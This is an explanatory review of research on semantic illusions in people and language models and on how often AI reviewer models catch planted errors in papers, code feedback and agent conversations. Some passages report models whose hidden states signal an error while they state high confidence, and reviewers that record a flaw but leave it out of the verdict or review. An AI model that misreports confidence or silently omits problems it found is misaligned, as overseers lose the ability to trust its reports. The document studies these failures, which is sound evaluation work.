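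The two middle rows make a fairer comparison, because both versions mention one apple and one pear before the ending. GEITje's surprisal was 4.4 higher when Megan had eaten the pear, so the model was sensitive to which fruit she ate. For a much smaller Dutch model with 125 million parameters, the difference was only about 1. Mentioning the uneaten apple greatly lowered GEITje's surprisal at the wrong ending, but not to the level of a right one.

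### What people's eyes and the models' insides add

Earlier researchers had recorded people's eye movements as they read the same stories. People read the incoherent ending faster when the story contained a matching distractor, such as the uneaten apple. When GEITje's surprisal at the critical words rose by one standard deviation, people spent about 7% longer on them in the first set of stories and 12% longer in the second.

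However, most of this relationship between surprisal and reading times disappeared when Takmaz and colleagues also accounted for which version people were reading. GEITje's surprisal and people's reading times both respond to the fruit, but once the version is known, surprisal adds little to predictions of how long people will look. The human illusion is also clearer in eye movements than in ratings. People can apparently read smoothly past a wrong word and still object to the story when asked, so neither fast reading nor low surprisal proves that an error went unnoticed.

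To find out which parts of a model produce the illusion, the researchers examined its attention heads, which bring information forward from earlier words. In a medium-sized Dutch GPT-2 model, they switched off the output of the 25 heads whose attention differed most between the two incoherent versions of the story. Surprisal changed in the three versions that mention an apple before the ending and stayed about the same in the one with only pears. Switching off the same heads had a similar effect on the stories about the manager and the assistant.

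Takmaz and colleagues conclude that these heads help track what "again" refers to, whether the link is real or illusory. But a head that merely makes repeated words more probable would produce the same result, because the version with only pears has no earlier apple to repeat. The experiment shows that these heads contribute to the drop in surprisal, but not that they represent coherence.

The researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that extract information from a model's internal activity. The best probe identified which of the four versions the model was reading 72% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When it was wrong, it mostly confused the two coherent versions with the illusion, which suggests that the model represents the illusory story as similar to a coherent one. But a probe can identify the version by detecting which fruits the story mentions and which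 one Megan ate, so its success doesn't mean that the model registers the ending as wrong. The 72% is also slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the stage of training that did best on the test stories.

### Asking what the sentence means

Surprisal and ratings measure comprehension only indirectly, and Zhang, Gibson and Davis recommended testing it directly. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) did this with people and 31 models in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*. People saw each sentence one word at a time, at two words per second, and had five seconds to answer a question about it. After the sentence about head injuries, the question was "Can you ignore head injuries?" The correct answer was "yes", because the sentence literally implies that you can.

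People answered only 28% of the depth-charge questions correctly. The table shows how four OpenAI models did on the same sentences and on simpler ones with an equally odd meaning, such as "Every head injury is severe enough to be ignored". The two reasoning models, o3 and GPT-5, used little reasoning.

| | Depth-charge sentences | Simpler sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 99% |
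| o3 | 64% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 83% | 94% |

GPT-4.1 and o3 almost always gave the odd answer when the wording was simple (second column), so most of their errors on the depth-charge sentences must come from the wording. If they were answering "no" just because ignoring a head injury is dangerous, whatever the sentence implies, they would have made the same errors with the simple wording.

Accuracy on the depth-charge sentences can be misleading on its own. A Llama model with one billion parameters scored 80% on them, nearly as high as GPT-5, but 74% on the simpler sentences. It probably just tended to answer "yes". The gap in accuracy between the two types of sentence is more informative, and it was 46 percentage points for GPT-4o and 11 for GPT-5. On this illusion, GPT-4o did about as badly as hurried people, while GPT-5 mostly judged the sentences by their literal meaning.

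More reasoning made little difference on the depth-charge sentences, raising o3's score by eight points and lowering GPT-5's by one. By contrast, it raised GPT-5's score from 32% to 87% on sentences that are sound but easy to misread, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods". With the comparative illusion, a reasoning model may only write more. Marjanovic, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote over 1,000 tokens more about these sentences than about sound ones, often repeating itself. Comparative and depth-charge sentences also continue to fool people when they have no deadline, unlike the original sentence with "ever".

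## Does a reviewer who passes an error fail to notice it or fail to report it?

A reviewer who approves a flawed text may have gone wrong at any of four stages. Suppose a reviewer model checks a summary of a company's accounts, and the summary mentions an "operating loss" where the accounts show an operating profit. To stop the error, the reviewer has to:

1. register it, so that the mismatch between "loss" and "profit" has some effect on its processing
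2. judge that it matters, and not dismiss it as a slip or a quirk of accounting
3. state it in the review
4. let it change the verdict

A failure at any stage lets the summary through, so the verdict alone doesn't show where the reviewer failed. Only a failure to notice the error is a semantic illusion in the strict sense. When DeepSeek-R1 was given unsolvable problems, it wrote down its doubts but usually answered anyway, so it must have failed at a later stage.

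A reviewer's recall is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes success at the stage before:

recall = P(registers) × P(judges important) × P(states) × P(changes verdict)

Suppose the four stages have success rates of 90%, 80%, 70% and 50%. Recall is then only 25%, even though the reviewer registers nine errors in ten. Perfect attention would raise recall to 28%, while rejecting every text with a stated error would raise it to 50%. Real stages are less distinct, because doubt comes in degrees and a reviewer can express a vague worry without having found the wrong word.

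### Do missed errors leave a trace in eye movements?

People can't report an error they are unaware of, so psychologists look for involuntary signs that a reader has detected one. Readers often linger on a word that doesn't fit or look back at earlier words. If they also do this with errors they never report, they must have detected those errors at some level.

Bohan and Sanford (2008), in *Semantic anomalies at the borderline of consciousness*, found no such sign. Bohan's doctoral thesis, *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* (2007), describes the experiment in full. Twenty-eight students read short stories while a device tracked their eyes. In one story, hijackers forced a plane to land, and the authorities "negotiated with the scared and desperate hostages". Authorities negotiate with hijackers, so "hostages" works like a strong impostor. In the version without the anomaly, the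 authorities "communicated" with the hostages.

The students' main task was to answer a question about each story. The experimenter also warned them that some stories might contain an out-of-place word, and asked them to report any they noticed. They reported 49.7% of the anomalies. All of them passed a multiple-choice knowledge check afterward, so ignorance doesn't explain the misses.

| | Anomaly reported | Anomaly missed | Sound version |
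|---|---|---|---|
| First look at the critical word | 291 ms | 269 ms | 278 ms |
| Total time on the critical word | 718 ms | 443 ms | 558 ms |
| Looked back at the five words before it | 63% | 40% | 46% |

When students reported an anomaly, they had spent more total time on the word and looked back more often. Their first look was not reliably longer, so they seem to have noticed the problem only after moving on. Hannon, Lennertz and Daneman (2007), in *Shallow semantic processing of text*, found a similar delay with sentences about a woman who was "bouncing all over" after taking too many "tranquillizing sedatives". Readers who reported the anomaly didn't spend longer on the phrase at first, but they spent longer rereading it.

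When Bohan's students missed an anomaly, they spent no more time on the word than readers of the version without the anomaly did. The table shows them spending less time, but that difference was not statistically reliable.

This is good evidence that missed anomalies disrupted reading less than reported ones did, but weaker evidence that they had no effect on it. The standard error of the difference between missed anomalies and sound words was 63 ms, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect an extra 50 ms. Students' attention had probably also drifted more often in the trials where they missed the anomaly. Inattentive people may read faster, which could hide a small slowdown at the wrong word. Students' first looks at the words just before the anomaly were shorter when they went on to miss it (237 ms, compared with 265 ms in sound stories), but Bohan doubts that this difference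 is real, because other measures and an earlier experiment didn't show it consistently.

Other experiments did find traces of undetected errors. Cook, Walsh and colleagues (2016), in *Validation of semantic illusions independent of anomaly detection*, tracked people's eyes as they read true and false statements, some of which contained a strong or weak impostor. Only detected weak impostors caused difficulty right away, but all impostors, including undetected ones, caused difficulty slightly later. In *Your Very Helpful Brain in Action*, a study of wrongly used opposites such as "high" for "low", readers likewise returned more often to wrong words they hadn't detected.

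In another experiment, Bohan made the stories harder by adding information and found a weak effect of missed anomalies on eye movements. Readers looked more often at anomalies they missed than at the same words in sound stories, and spent longer on the words that followed. Bohan also describes a 1995 experiment in which homophone errors (words that sound like the right one) disrupted readers' eye movements even when the errors went undetected.

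An unexpected word can slow readers down a little without their registering that anything is wrong. In *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected*, Staub, Wolf and Dillon gave readers ungrammatical sentences such as "The editor of the magazines are reviewing the articles". Readers accepted most of them, and read the ones they accepted only very slightly more slowly than correct sentences. The verb's higher surprisal explained this delay entirely. Some of the traces in the other studies may have the same cause.

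Readers can also look at an error without noticing it. In Staub, Dodge and Cohen's *Failure to detect function word repetitions and omissions in reading* (2018), people read sentences such as "Amanda jumped off the the swing". Even when they looked directly at both instances of "the", they noticed the repetition only 66% of the time.

### Do missed errors leave a trace in the brain?

Electrodes on the scalp can pick up responses that eye movements don't show. A word that obviously doesn't fit, as in "she cleaned the floors with mud", typically produces a negative shift in voltage about 400 milliseconds later, called the N400. Sanford, Leuthold and colleagues (2011), in *Anomalies at the Borderline of Awareness*, compared these easy anomalies with harder ones like the question about burying survivors. The easy anomalies produced an N400, but the hard ones didn't, even when people detected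 them. The researchers found no evidence that people unconsciously detected the hard anomalies they missed, and concluded that readers who miss an anomaly don't use the relevant part of the word's meaning.

An experiment of this kind in Bohan's thesis gave a less clear result. People detected 73% of the hard anomalies, and only the detected ones produced a positive voltage shift, from about 500 to 900 milliseconds after the word. However, between 200 and 500 milliseconds the voltage was slightly more negative for missed anomalies than for words that made sense, a difference that was mostly just short of statistical significance.

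Bohan offers three explanations. The brain might have registered the anomaly without the reader becoming aware of it, the result might be a fluke from a small number of missed trials, or it might reflect readers' lack of confidence in their answers. A fluke seems quite likely, since a later version of the experiment with spoken stories didn't reproduce the difference. Lack of confidence would fit Beucler and colleagues' finding that people who missed an impostor were less confident.

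People who miss an anomaly mostly seem to fail at the first stage, or to register the anomaly too weakly to recognise it as an error. The later stages probably matter less in these experiments, because participants knew they were supposed to report errors and had little reason not to. A human reviewer at work may notice an error and say nothing, for instance to avoid an argument, but these studies don't measure how often that happens.

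### Reading an error signal inside a model

Researchers can inspect a model's internal activity more directly than a person's. Each layer of a model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) investigated whether hidden states reveal when a model's own solution to a math problem is wrong, using nine open models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

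They had each model solve 100 problems, saved the hidden state at the end of each solution, and labeled the solution right or wrong. They then trained a linear probe on these examples:

P(error) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights that the probe learns, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results, and σ turns the total into a probability. The model doesn't change.

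The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong solution a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. On 200 new problems, the probe scored 0.95 for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba. It scored between 0.72 and 0.85 for the other four models with results on new problems.

Qwen's own statements carried some information about its errors, but much less than the probe could extract. Its stated confidence averaged 4.87 out of 5 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones, with an AUROC of only 0.67. Asking the model whether its solution was true gave a slightly higher AUROC of 0.72.

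Yuan and colleagues also applied a probe to the hidden state after only the first step of a solution. The probe scored 0.79, while a classifier that used the words of the same step scored 0.59. They conclude that the model detects its errors internally and conceals them. But the classifier used only word counts, so a careful human reader might have found more clues in the text.

Another possible explanation for the early signal is that the probe detects how hard the problem is for the model, since the first step may contain no error yet. To check this, Yuan and colleagues had models attempt 50 problems five times each and compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average error score was 0.48 for wrong attempts and 0.28 for right ones, so difficulty isn't the whole explanation. The gap was smaller for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, at 0.50 and 0.45. For a small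 reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, the difference was not statistically significant and ran in the opposite direction. These comparisons used only 13 to 24 problems per model, so it remains unclear how much of the signal concerns specific errors.

### Four attempts to put the signal to use

If a model has a signal that its solution is wrong, it might be able to use that signal to do better. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of doing this with Qwen models of three and seven billion parameters.

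They began by weakening the signal while the model was writing, in the hope that removing the pattern associated with errors would remove the errors. This is known as steering:

h′ = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ

The vector ŵ points in the direction that the probe associates with errors, and α sets how strongly to push the hidden state away from it. Accuracy rose by at most three percentage points in the smaller model and four in the larger one. The strongest setting lowered the smaller model's accuracy by six points.

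They also had each model write up to 12 solutions to a problem and used the probe to select the one with the lowest error score. With 12 solutions, the smaller model reached 62% accuracy this way, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. At least one of the 12 solutions was right for 88% of the problems, so this method often selected a wrong solution when a right one was available. This is surprising for a probe with an AUROC of 0.95, unless much of that score comes from telling hard problems from easy ones, which doesn't help in choosing between solutions to the same problem.

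Asking the models to revise their solutions didn't help either. Accuracy fell by three points when they revised every solution, and rose by just one point when they revised only the wrong ones. The models apparently couldn't find a right answer in these cases, so a better warning would have made little difference.

Finally, the researchers copied hidden states from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. Replacing the hidden states completely cut the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to 35%. Blending the old and new states equally cut it to zero, and the model's output became incoherent. A milder change, subtracting only the error direction, left the smaller model at 65% but raised the larger one from 33% to 47%. This rise, which Yuan and colleagues don't discuss, is one of the few hints that changing the signal might help.

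They conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", and compare it to a thermometer, which can show a fever but can't cure it. The comparison is fair, because a probe only finds a pattern that accompanies errors. Suppose a hidden state had two numbers, and the model's answer depended only on the first. If the second tended to be higher on hard problems, a probe could use it to predict errors, but changing it wouldn't change the answer. The same caution applies to the probe that distinguished coherent from incoherent stories about Megan's fruit.

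However, the fourth experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because blending the hidden states of two different texts could disrupt a model even if the model doesn't use the error signal.

The more important limitation for a reviewer is that these experiments tested whether models could correct their errors, which is harder than reporting them. The reviewer of the company accounts only has to say that "loss" is wrong. Yuan and colleagues studied models' solutions to math problems, not their reviews of other texts, and they suggest training models to act on the signal but didn't test it. Their results show that a model can state high confidence in a solution while its hidden states indicate an error, but not that a reviewer model has a similar signal for every error it passes.

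### A reviewer whose notes went nowhere

A model can also find a problem and write it down without changing the outcome. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe such a case in an AI agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. They work for Lumivate and studied their own company's product.

The agent searches the menu, fills a cart and places the order once the customer confirms it. To test the agent, a program generated conversations in English and Mandarin in which the customer usually spoke five to nine times. A reviewer model then passed or failed each conversation in three categories: understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice and personalising the service. The reviewer could also add a note about a suspected bug.

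In one set of 220 rounds, the reviewer wrote such a note 125 times. The table shows what the notes were about and how many the reviewer filed under "brand voice".

| Subject of the note | Notes | Filed under "brand voice" | Blocked a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order confirmation and similar safeguards | 105 | 104 | 0 |
| Contents of the cart | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Tone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Knowledge and tools | 2 | 2 | 0 |
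| Other | 8 | 5 | 0 |

Of the 114 notes about order confirmation or the cart, 113 were under "brand voice". In one type of conversation, the customer mentions a dairy allergy partway through and then asks to confirm the order anyway. The agent should check the cart for dairy before confirming. This has nothing to do with tone, but the form had no category for safety or for keeping track of an order.

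None of the notes could have blocked a release, because the software that decided on releases didn't take them as input. It failed a round only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. In an earlier set of 381 rounds, it failed 121, all because the agent hadn't responded. It passed all 144 rounds in which the agent had responded and the reviewer had noted a quality problem.

If the notes were correct, the reviewer had noticed the problems, judged them worth mentioning and stated them, so the failure came only at the last stage and a better model would not have prevented it. In a separate batch of 100 rounds, human review found 23 defects and the release check flagged none. This 0% recall reflects how the company connected its software and is almost no evidence of what the model noticed.

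Many of the notes may have been false alarms, though. Two people independently read 80 rounds without seeing the reviewer's notes. One found defects in 15 rounds and the other in nine. Together they flagged 16 rounds, or 20%, whereas the reviewer wrote a note on 57% of the rounds in its set. Zhang and colleagues point out that careful people also miss defects, and seven of the eight disagreements between the two readers were real defects that one reader had missed. Still, it would be surprising if the two had missed most of the defects. Nearly half of all rounds received a note about confirmation or similar safeguards, so this may partly have been a stock complaint. The researchers sorted the notes by keyword and didn't check each one against a human verdict, so the reviewer's recall and false alarm rate remain unknown.

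A release check that never flags quality problems also makes it impossible to estimate how many there are. If a check has recall r and false alarm rate f, and reports a share a of all items as flawed, the true share of flawed items is

π = (a − f) / (r − f)

For example, if a check flags 10% of items, catches 20% of the flawed ones and never raises a false alarm, then half of the items are flawed. But if the check ignores quality completely, a, r and f are all zero. The formula then becomes zero divided by zero, and the absence of flags would be consistent with any number of flaws.

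Zhang and colleagues recommend adding the missing categories and letting serious notes block a release, but they haven't tested either change. They expect the reviewer would still overlook some defects that depend on several turns of the conversation, such as when "confirm my order" refers to an offer the agent made three turns earlier. They suggest catching these by giving the reviewer a record of how the cart and the current offer changed.

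A reviewer's own verdict can also fail to reflect its concerns. In *BadScientist* (2025), Jiang, Feng and colleagues found that AI reviewers of scientific papers often raised concerns about a paper's integrity and still scored it high enough for acceptance. Unlike in the ordering system, the same model wrote both the concern and the score, so the failure lay in how it weighed what it had found.

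## How many errors do models find when asked to review?

In 2024, Doddapaneni and colleagues planted errors in answers and found that the models grading them often didn't lower the marks. The same year, Kamoi and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could detect real errors in other models' responses. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of the ordering agent, describe the models' recall in that test as very low and far below that of people.

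Results since then range from almost no recall to 97%. Differences in the tests' instructions, the errors they contained and the rules for counting an error as caught explain much of this range, though the tests also used different models.

### Four tests that disagree

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 language models each write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models, counting a piece as invalid if it suggested something incorrect or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

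Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right more than 92% of the time. Overall accuracy therefore barely measures how well these judges detect errors.

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used much longer texts, papers from a leading machine-learning conference. GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a central claim in each paper and rewrote one or more passages so that the claim no longer held but the text still read coherently. A fresh copy of the same model then looked for the error, and the researchers discarded any error that it found or judged too easy. This left 39% of Gemini's errors and 7% of GPT-5's, for a final set of 713 papers with one error each.

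Five models read these papers and listed up to ten suspect passages, starting with the most serious. The table shows how often they found the planted error.

| | First guess | First three | First ten | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 7.7 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5.4 |
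| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 3.8 |

GPT-5 leads partly because it lists more guesses. On their first three guesses, the five models were less than seven percentage points apart. GPT-5 would find more than 39.1% of ordinary planted errors, because the set contains only errors that at least one strong model had already missed.

The third test comes from *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, in which Dycke and Gurevych (2026) compared automatic reviews of papers before and after they broke the logic connecting the results to the claims. The flaws had no significant effect on the reviews. According to Xi and colleagues, the test measured how far the reviews shifted toward comments on soundness, so a few reviews could have mentioned the flaw without affecting the result.

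*ProReviewer* (2026) instead counted individual catches on 115 of the same flawed papers. The best system, which *ProReviewer* introduces, listed the planted error among a paper's weaknesses 27% of the time. Three others, all running on a much larger model, did so 15% to 21% of the time. In some of the misses, the system had identified the error in its working log but left it out of the review.

The fourth test, which appeared online in 2026, had the opposite result. It used 59 flaws planted in short descriptions of machine-learning experiments. In one, the experimenters limited a rival method's network to the size of a much smaller component, supposedly to make the comparison fair. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google found between 86% and 97% of the flaws.

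These high scores are weak evidence, because the test has no named author and a single language model did the scoring. The models listed every flaw they could find and got credit if they ranked the planted flaw as critical or notable. Long lists could therefore have raised the scores, and the task included no sound experiments to check for false alarms.

### A review or a search for errors?

The tests differed partly in what they asked the models to do. A model asked for a review may summarise the paper, praise it and suggest further work without checking any numbers. Xi and colleagues describe an early study in which Liu and Shah wrote 13 papers, each with a deliberate error. Models such as GPT-4 struggled to find the errors when told to review the papers, but did better when told to look for errors.

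Thirteen papers are too few to say how large the effect is. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested it with 145 errors planted in 55 conference papers. Most of the errors contradicted something elsewhere in the paper, such as a speed-up of 2.5 times in the introduction but 2.25 times in the results. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. When told to check the paper's numbers and its descriptions of figures, they found 22.2%. However, Alharbi used that instruction only on papers with planted errors, so it may just have made the models more ready to object.

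A larger test with newer models did include clean papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers, all of which appeared after the models' training data ended. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and concerned mathematics, numbers, citations or general matters such as a contradiction between the abstract and the text. The models received either a one-sentence prompt asking for a referee report or a 978-line prompt explaining how to check for each type of error. The table shows recall with the short prompt and then with the detailed one.

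| | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% → 61.3% | 63.9% → 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% → 53.3% | 43.9% → 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% → 37.3% | 11.1% → 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with tools | 28.8% → 61.0% | 34.4% → 73.3% |

The detailed prompt most helped the models that did worst with the short one. With the short prompt, GPT-5.5 found about five times as many errors as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Much of that gap probably comes from differences in how the models interpret a request for a referee report, because Gemini found far more errors when told to look for them.

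In the last row of the table, Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed astrophysics papers inside Claude Code, a coding agent that can run programs and download papers. It had the same tools with both prompts. With the short prompt, it read each paper and replied without writing any scripts, and it caught 42% of the numerical errors. With the detailed prompt, it wrote 21 scripts to check the papers' calculations and caught 91%.

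### Does higher recall bring more false alarms?

GPT-5.5 found more of the planted errors with the detailed prompt, and it didn't do so by objecting more often, at least in the machine-learning papers. On the 15 clean papers, it raised 131 objections with the short prompt, 12 of them clearly false, and only 69 with the detailed prompt, nine of them false.

Zubeldia and colleagues report false alarms as a share of all objections. GPT-5.5's share rose from 9% to 13% only because the model made fewer correct objections of a general kind, though the increase makes it seem less reliable. This measure differs from the false alarm rate used for the Moses questions, and the two can move in opposite directions.

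Language models did most of the checking of these objections. The researchers checked the objections about mathematics with part of Skepthical, a reviewer they had built and were also testing. Skepthical's low false alarm figures, 2.8% and 4.0% of objections, are therefore less independent than the rest.

In the programming test, by contrast, higher recall came entirely from a greater readiness to object. For a judge that rejects 25% of the invalid feedback and 4% of the valid feedback, sensitivity is

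d′ = z(0.25) − z(0.04) = −0.67 − (−1.75) ≈ 1.1

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest recall of the 14 judges, at 53.5%, but it also rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback:

d′ = z(0.535) − z(0.162) = 0.09 − (−0.99) ≈ 1.1

On this measure, Gemini was no better than the more agreeable judges at telling good feedback from bad.

Combining the judges didn't help much either. When Jain and colleagues treated feedback as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges objected, they caught 30.9% of the invalid feedback, compared with 19.2% by majority vote. If the judges had been missing different items, at least four would have objected to invalid feedback much more often.

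### Long papers and long lists

A long paper has more places where a reviewer can overlook an error, and contradictory statements may be many pages apart. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of reading the same papers. In the first, the model read the whole paper at once and listed the problems. In the second, it read one passage at a time and compared it with the neighboring passages and a running summary of the definitions, equations and claims so far. The table shows recall for four of the models on 24 papers from eight fields.

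| | Whole paper at once | Passage by passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.8% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 31.0% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 14.7% | 33.0% |

Reading the text in passages clearly helped, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. The second method also gave the model a list of things to check in every passage and produced many more comments, which Nguyen and colleagues consider its main advantage. Short texts don't guarantee good results, since the judges of feedback on students' programs missed most of the errors.

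A model that makes more comments has more chances to hit a planted error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5, set to reason at length, caught 71 with 512 comments. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 with 227 comments, and Reviewer3, a commercial tool, caught 30 with 125.

GPT-5.5 made about seven comments for each planted error it caught, and the other two made about four. Many of the remaining comments may have been correct, since real papers have their own flaws, but Litvak didn't check them. The number of comments doesn't fully explain how many errors a model caught, because GPT-5.5 without the extra reasoning made 704 comments and caught only 66 errors.

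In the test by Xi and colleagues, GPT-5 found twice as many errors within ten guesses as within three, so for someone who has time to check only three objections per paper, the ranking matters more than the total. A reader would get the full benefit of its 39.1% recall only by reading the whole list and recognising the right item.

### Which errors do models miss?

In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, reading passage by passage helped models most with errors that depend on the surrounding text. GPT-5.5's recall rose from 67% to 85% for flawed experiments and from 67% to 83% for false claims. Its recall rose only from 46% to 47% for small changes to formulas, such as a flipped sign or a wrong index.

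The low figure for formulas is surprising, because a wrong sign is easy to see once someone points it out. Part of the explanation may be that some of the changes weren't errors. The researchers checked a sample of 40 changes by hand and judged 33 to be genuine errors, two not to be errors and five ambiguous. The doubtful cases were mostly altered numbers and empirical claims.

Zubeldia and colleagues' results were much better for numerical and mathematical errors. With the detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 caught 91% of both kinds in the machine-learning papers. The subtle numerical errors included a number in the abstract that differed from the one in the main text in the second decimal place, which a model can detect by comparing the two. Reviewers generally caught a larger share of the more severe errors, but the three strongest still caught 57% to 73% of the subtle ones.

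Citation errors were harder to catch, at least in astrophysics. These errors misstated what a cited paper had found or credited a method to the wrong paper. GPT-5.5 caught only 18% of them in astrophysics with the detailed prompt, compared with 58% in machine learning. Skepthical, which always downloads and reads the cited papers, caught 47% in astrophysics and 53% in machine learning. Claude Code could also have downloaded the papers cited in astrophysics but never did.

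Zubeldia and colleagues conclude that the models have better knowledge of the machine-learning literature than of the astrophysics literature. General knowledge was also enough to detect more of the machine-learning errors, 14 of 45 compared with four of 45 in astrophysics. When finding an error depends on what a cited paper reports, a model without that knowledge has to look the paper up, because reading more attentively won't reveal the error.

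Missing information is even harder to notice. Litvak's first set of planted errors was too easy for the models, so he made the next set harder by deleting text as well as altering it. In one paper, he removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a careful reviewer should ask whether they had tried several analyses and reported only those with favorable results.

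Together, the systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions. These misses don't resemble the Moses illusion, because a deleted sentence leaves no wrong word to notice. To catch an omission, the reviewer has to know what the paper should contain.

Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* describes a test with 91 real errors from 83 published papers, each serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model found only about 21%. These errors are probably harder to find than average, because the papers' authors and reviewers had missed them. The test also predates the models of 2026.

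### Are newer models better reviewers?

Comparing results within a single test is safer than comparing the 39.1% that GPT-5 achieved in 2025 with the 71% or more that GPT-5.5 achieved in several tests in 2026. Xi and colleagues had removed the easy errors from their set, and the later researchers hadn't filtered theirs in this way.

Newer models did not consistently catch more errors in Litvak's results. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 caught 15 more errors than GPT-5.4, but Claude Opus 4.8 caught seven fewer than Opus 4.6. Litvak warns against drawing conclusions from differences of a few errors. Reasoning had no consistent effect either, as GPT-5.5 caught five more errors with it and GPT-5.4 caught four fewer.

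Recent judges seem quite sensitive to bad arguments on a simpler task. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested whether judges changed their verdict when a logical fallacy was added to a response. The median judge of 2026 did so 93% of the time. But the judge only had to react to a flawed response, while a reviewer of a whole paper has to find the flaw and describe it.

The newest models in the planted-error tests are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. No one seems to have run such tests on the stronger models that followed, such as Claude Fable 5, so the best models available at the end of 2026 probably have higher recall than the figures here.

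### When the answer key contradicts the judge

Reviewer models often receive a reference answer and only have to say whether another answer matches it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the reference answer is wrong. They took questions from four collections and replaced the correct reference answers with other names or terms. In one case, they replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper, or with Joyce John II, who has nothing to do with football.

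The judge then graded two answers, one that matched the altered key and one that matched the original. It should have accepted the first and rejected the second, regardless of what it had learned about football in training. The table shows the accuracy of four of the 13 judges on science questions, first with the original key and then with the altered one.

| | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
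|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, and GPT-4o and the ordinary Qwen model seem to have rejected nearly every answer when the replacement was random. The judges' most common mistake was to reject an answer that matched the altered key. Step-by-step reasoning, worked examples and more detailed instructions didn't solve the problem.

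In another condition, Lee and colleagues chose questions that a judge answered wrongly and put that wrong answer in the key. Accuracy was almost the same as with the original key, so the judges had not simply misunderstood the task. They could follow a wrong key, but often failed to when it contradicted their own answers.

Like people who answer "two" to the Moses question, these judges relied on a stored fact instead of the text. But people miss a replacement more often when it is close to the original, whereas the judges did worse when it was far-fetched. They probably detected that the key was wrong and did not follow it, so this is better described as a failure to follow instructions than as a semantic illusion.

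GPT-5 lost less than three percentage points on all four collections, which suggests that the problem has become much smaller. However, *Task Matters* (2025) reports that GPT-4o also leaned toward its own knowledge when judging answers, and warns that stronger models could be worse because GPT-5.2 was especially sensitive to conflicts between a text and its own knowledge. That warning is based on how GPT-5.2 answered questions, not how it graded answers, so GPT-5's results as a judge are better evidence.

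### Careless reading or missing expertise?

None of these tests checks whether the reviewer knew enough to recognize each planted error, so a missed error could mean that the reviewer read carelessly, lacked the knowledge, or noticed the error and said nothing. Some comparisons still favor one explanation over the others.

Claude Code's results on numerical errors fit shallow reading best. With the same model and tools, it caught more than twice as many of these errors in astrophysics when the prompt told it what to check. A smaller share of its objections to clean papers were false with that prompt, so it wasn't just objecting more freely. It could already find the errors, but it didn't do the checking when the prompt was a one-sentence request for a referee report. Good-enough processing makes a similar prediction for people.

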